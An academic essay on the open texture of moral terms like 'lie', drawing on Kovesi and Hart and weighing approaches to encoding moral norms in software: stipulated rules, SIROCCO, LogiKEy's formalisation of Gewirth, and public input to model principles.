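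When Kovesi wrote, speakers could assume that whoever chose a sentence for its effect also had some idea whether it was true. That assumption has failed, much as egg donation upset an assumption behind "mother", so we doubt whether the advert is a lie. Asking why we have the notion of a lie no longer resolves the doubt. The advert counts as a lie if we have the notion to discourage people from spreading falsehoods for gain, but not if we have it to single out people who knowingly betray a trust. These two purposes had usually picked out the same acts, so nobody had needed to choose between them. The advert also counts against Kovesi's argument for watertight terms, because a definition of lying could cover every possible statement, belief and intention of a speaker and still omit a sentence selected for its effect without anyone considering whether it was true.

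### No court for morals

If a customer sued the dealer under a statute against misleading adverts, a court would decide whether the statute applied, and its decision would bind the parties even if it was a poor one. No court or legislature can settle the moral question in this way. If a parliament legalises assisted dying, a doctor who follows the new law does not commit murder in the legal sense. Someone who still believes the doctor is a murderer may be mistaken, but parliament's vote does not show that they are.

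Kovesi uses a comparison he got from Austin. Before levers were manufactured, a lever was any object that could lift something in a particular way. Once shops sold levers, a shop assistant could no longer fetch a suitable piece of metal from the yard, because buying and selling had introduced new criteria. Kovesi remarks that law has standardised some moral notions, as manufacturing standardised tables. The legal concept of murder is standardised like the lever sold in shops, but people applying the moral concept still have to ask whether an act fits the concept's purpose, and they may disagree about what that purpose is.

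This contrast has limits. Churches and professional bodies rule on moral questions, and their members may treat the rulings as final. But a member who concludes that a ruling is morally wrong has no reason to go on treating the moral question as closed, whereas a court's judgment remains the law even if a litigant thinks it wrong. The lack of an authority also doesn't mean that people can use moral words however they like. Kovesi holds that their use follows public rules, so a dealer does not make a false advert honest by calling it "optimised".

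One conclusion is that moral norms are harder to encode than legal ones, because no one has the authority to settle cases in the penumbra. The program for the park can refer an unusual machine to a warden, whose answer decides the case, but a program that asks someone whether Lie(x) holds gets only that person's opinion. Past answers to moral questions do not become precedents either, since the reason model depends on courts whose decisions bind later ones.

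In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a range of tasks that people do entirely on computers. One example is planning care for a 72-year-old with lung cancer whose family disagrees about how aggressive treatment should be. Li separates uncertainty, where information is missing, from equivocality, where people interpret the same information in conflicting ways. More data can reduce uncertainty, but Li argues that it cannot settle what "quality of life" requires for this family. Such questions, Li argues, need human deliberation and legitimation, so people should lead and AI should support them.

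The distinction is a good one and fits the advert, since everyone may know exactly how the program chose the sentence. But Li's category of "normative open texture" includes vague, changing and permanently contested norms, which need different treatment. A threshold may be enough for a vague norm, but when the norm is contested, deliberation may leave the family as divided as before. Putting a doctor in charge then has the value of ensuring that somebody answers for the decision, but it does not settle what the moral words mean.

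The opposite conclusion is that moral norms are easier to encode, because a designer does not have to be faithful to an authoritative text. She may stipulate a rule for a narrow domain and let people judge it by its results. The owner of an online car market might write:

Block(a) if States(a, p) and ContradictsRecords(p)

The rule blocks the advert about the single owner without settling whether anyone lied, and it allows the remark about insurance. After a few months the owner can count the buyers who were misled and the honest sellers who were blocked by a mistake in the records, and then revise the rule. Her rule does not use the word "lie", so no judge will tell her that she has misread it. Hart objected that a rigid definition decides cases before anyone knows what they will be, but the owner can change hers as soon as she sees a bad result.

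She still has to decide which results are bad. If a buyer complains that the remark about insurance misled him, she must consider whether the seller wronged him or he should have asked another question. Her rule let her postpone this moral question. That helps her, because the question is easier to answer with an actual complaint in front of her, but it harms the buyers who are misled in the meantime. The method also depends on a narrow domain. A market deals with a few kinds of statement, and sellers who dislike its rules can go elsewhere. A household robot that must not lie would need rules for condolences, surprise parties and bedtime stories.

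The two conclusions are therefore compatible. A stipulated rule is easier to build than an encoding of a statute, but it is harder to justify as an encoding of "do not lie", because no official can certify the encoding.

### Borrowing a board, a theorem or a public

Researchers in machine ethics try to give machines ways to apply moral norms. One of them, the computer scientist Bruce McLaren, chose to work on engineering ethics, where a board rules on moral questions much as a court would. The board belongs to the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States and publishes opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular cases. In one case, tenants were suing their landlord over defects in a building, and the landlord's lawyer hired an engineer to inspect it. The engineer found structural faults that endangered the tenants, but kept them confidential on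 the lawyer's instructions. The code requires engineers both to protect the public's safety and to respect clients' confidences. The board held that his silence was unethical.

McLaren's program SIROCCO, which he described in 2003, used the links the board had made in past opinions between provisions of the code and specific facts, rather than trying to define terms such as "public safety". A person transcribed a new case into a restricted language, and the program searched for earlier cases with a similar structure and listed the provisions and opinions that might be relevant. McLaren compared these lists with what the board had cited. SIROCCO did better than both a full-text search program and a version of itself without the board's links.

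SIROCCO's results are evidence that past applications of an open-textured principle can help people find the principles that bear on a new case. The program left the moral decision to its user, so its results are not evidence that a program can make one. The standard of success also came from the board's rulings, and nobody has published an agreed set of rulings on "lying" in general against which to mark a program's answers.

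LogiKEy, the framework for experimenting with different logics for norms, starts from theories instead of rulings. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* describes how its developers formalised an argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth reasoned that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being in order to act at all, and so must claim a right to them and grant other agents the same right. The conclusion is:

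PPA(x) → RightTo(x, FWB)

PPA(x) means that x is a "prospective purposive agent", someone who acts voluntarily for a purpose, and FWB stands for freedom and well-being. Having a right to something is defined as it being obligatory that nobody interferes with it. Using a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, the researchers confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises. They also found some minor flaws in Gewirth's argument that they could fix.

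The proof leaves FWB, Good and InterferesWith undefined. Axioms restrict them, for example by stating that an agent needs freedom and well-being for any purpose, but do not determine which acts count as interference. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient may interfere with his freedom in order to restore his well-being. The dealer's advert may interfere with a buyer's freedom to choose, or merely give her a bad reason for choosing. Someone could accept every line of the proof and take either view.

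LogiKEy's developers rely on experts to keep revising the meaning of a vague term, as with "vehicle". They also suggest that a team might design new ethical rules from scratch, for autonomous cars for instance, which would be stipulation like the market owner's. The software can show that a proposed meaning of "interferes" would forbid surgery, but the experts have to judge that surgery is permissible.

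A third approach is to ask the public. In the Collective Constitution, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, members of the public voted on principles for a language model to follow. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* objects that a vote for a principle such as "good for humanity" leaves the model to interpret it, and that majority voting overrides people with other values. The paper proposes using Hart's interplay of rules and cases. When someone supports a principle, a language model would generate examples of it in different circumstances, and that person would mark the ones that match what they meant. Researchers could then look for cases on which people agree even though they chose different principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements".

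For "lying", this would probably work well in the poker player's case. People who think deception is wrong because it does harm and people who think it is wrong because it shows disrespect can both excuse him, for their own reasons. A model would learn more from a record of their agreement than from either principle. The record would also have a better claim to legitimacy than a definition chosen by a few engineers, although it would not bind anyone who disagreed.

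The proposal has not been tested, and the paper identifies a weakness that matters a great deal for open texture. A language model may mostly generate examples close to a word's typical meaning, so participants would see many crashed cars and few unread adverts. Researchers could add a new case after someone complained about it, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give the earlier answers. The paper also leaves open which decisions should count as precedents for later ones.
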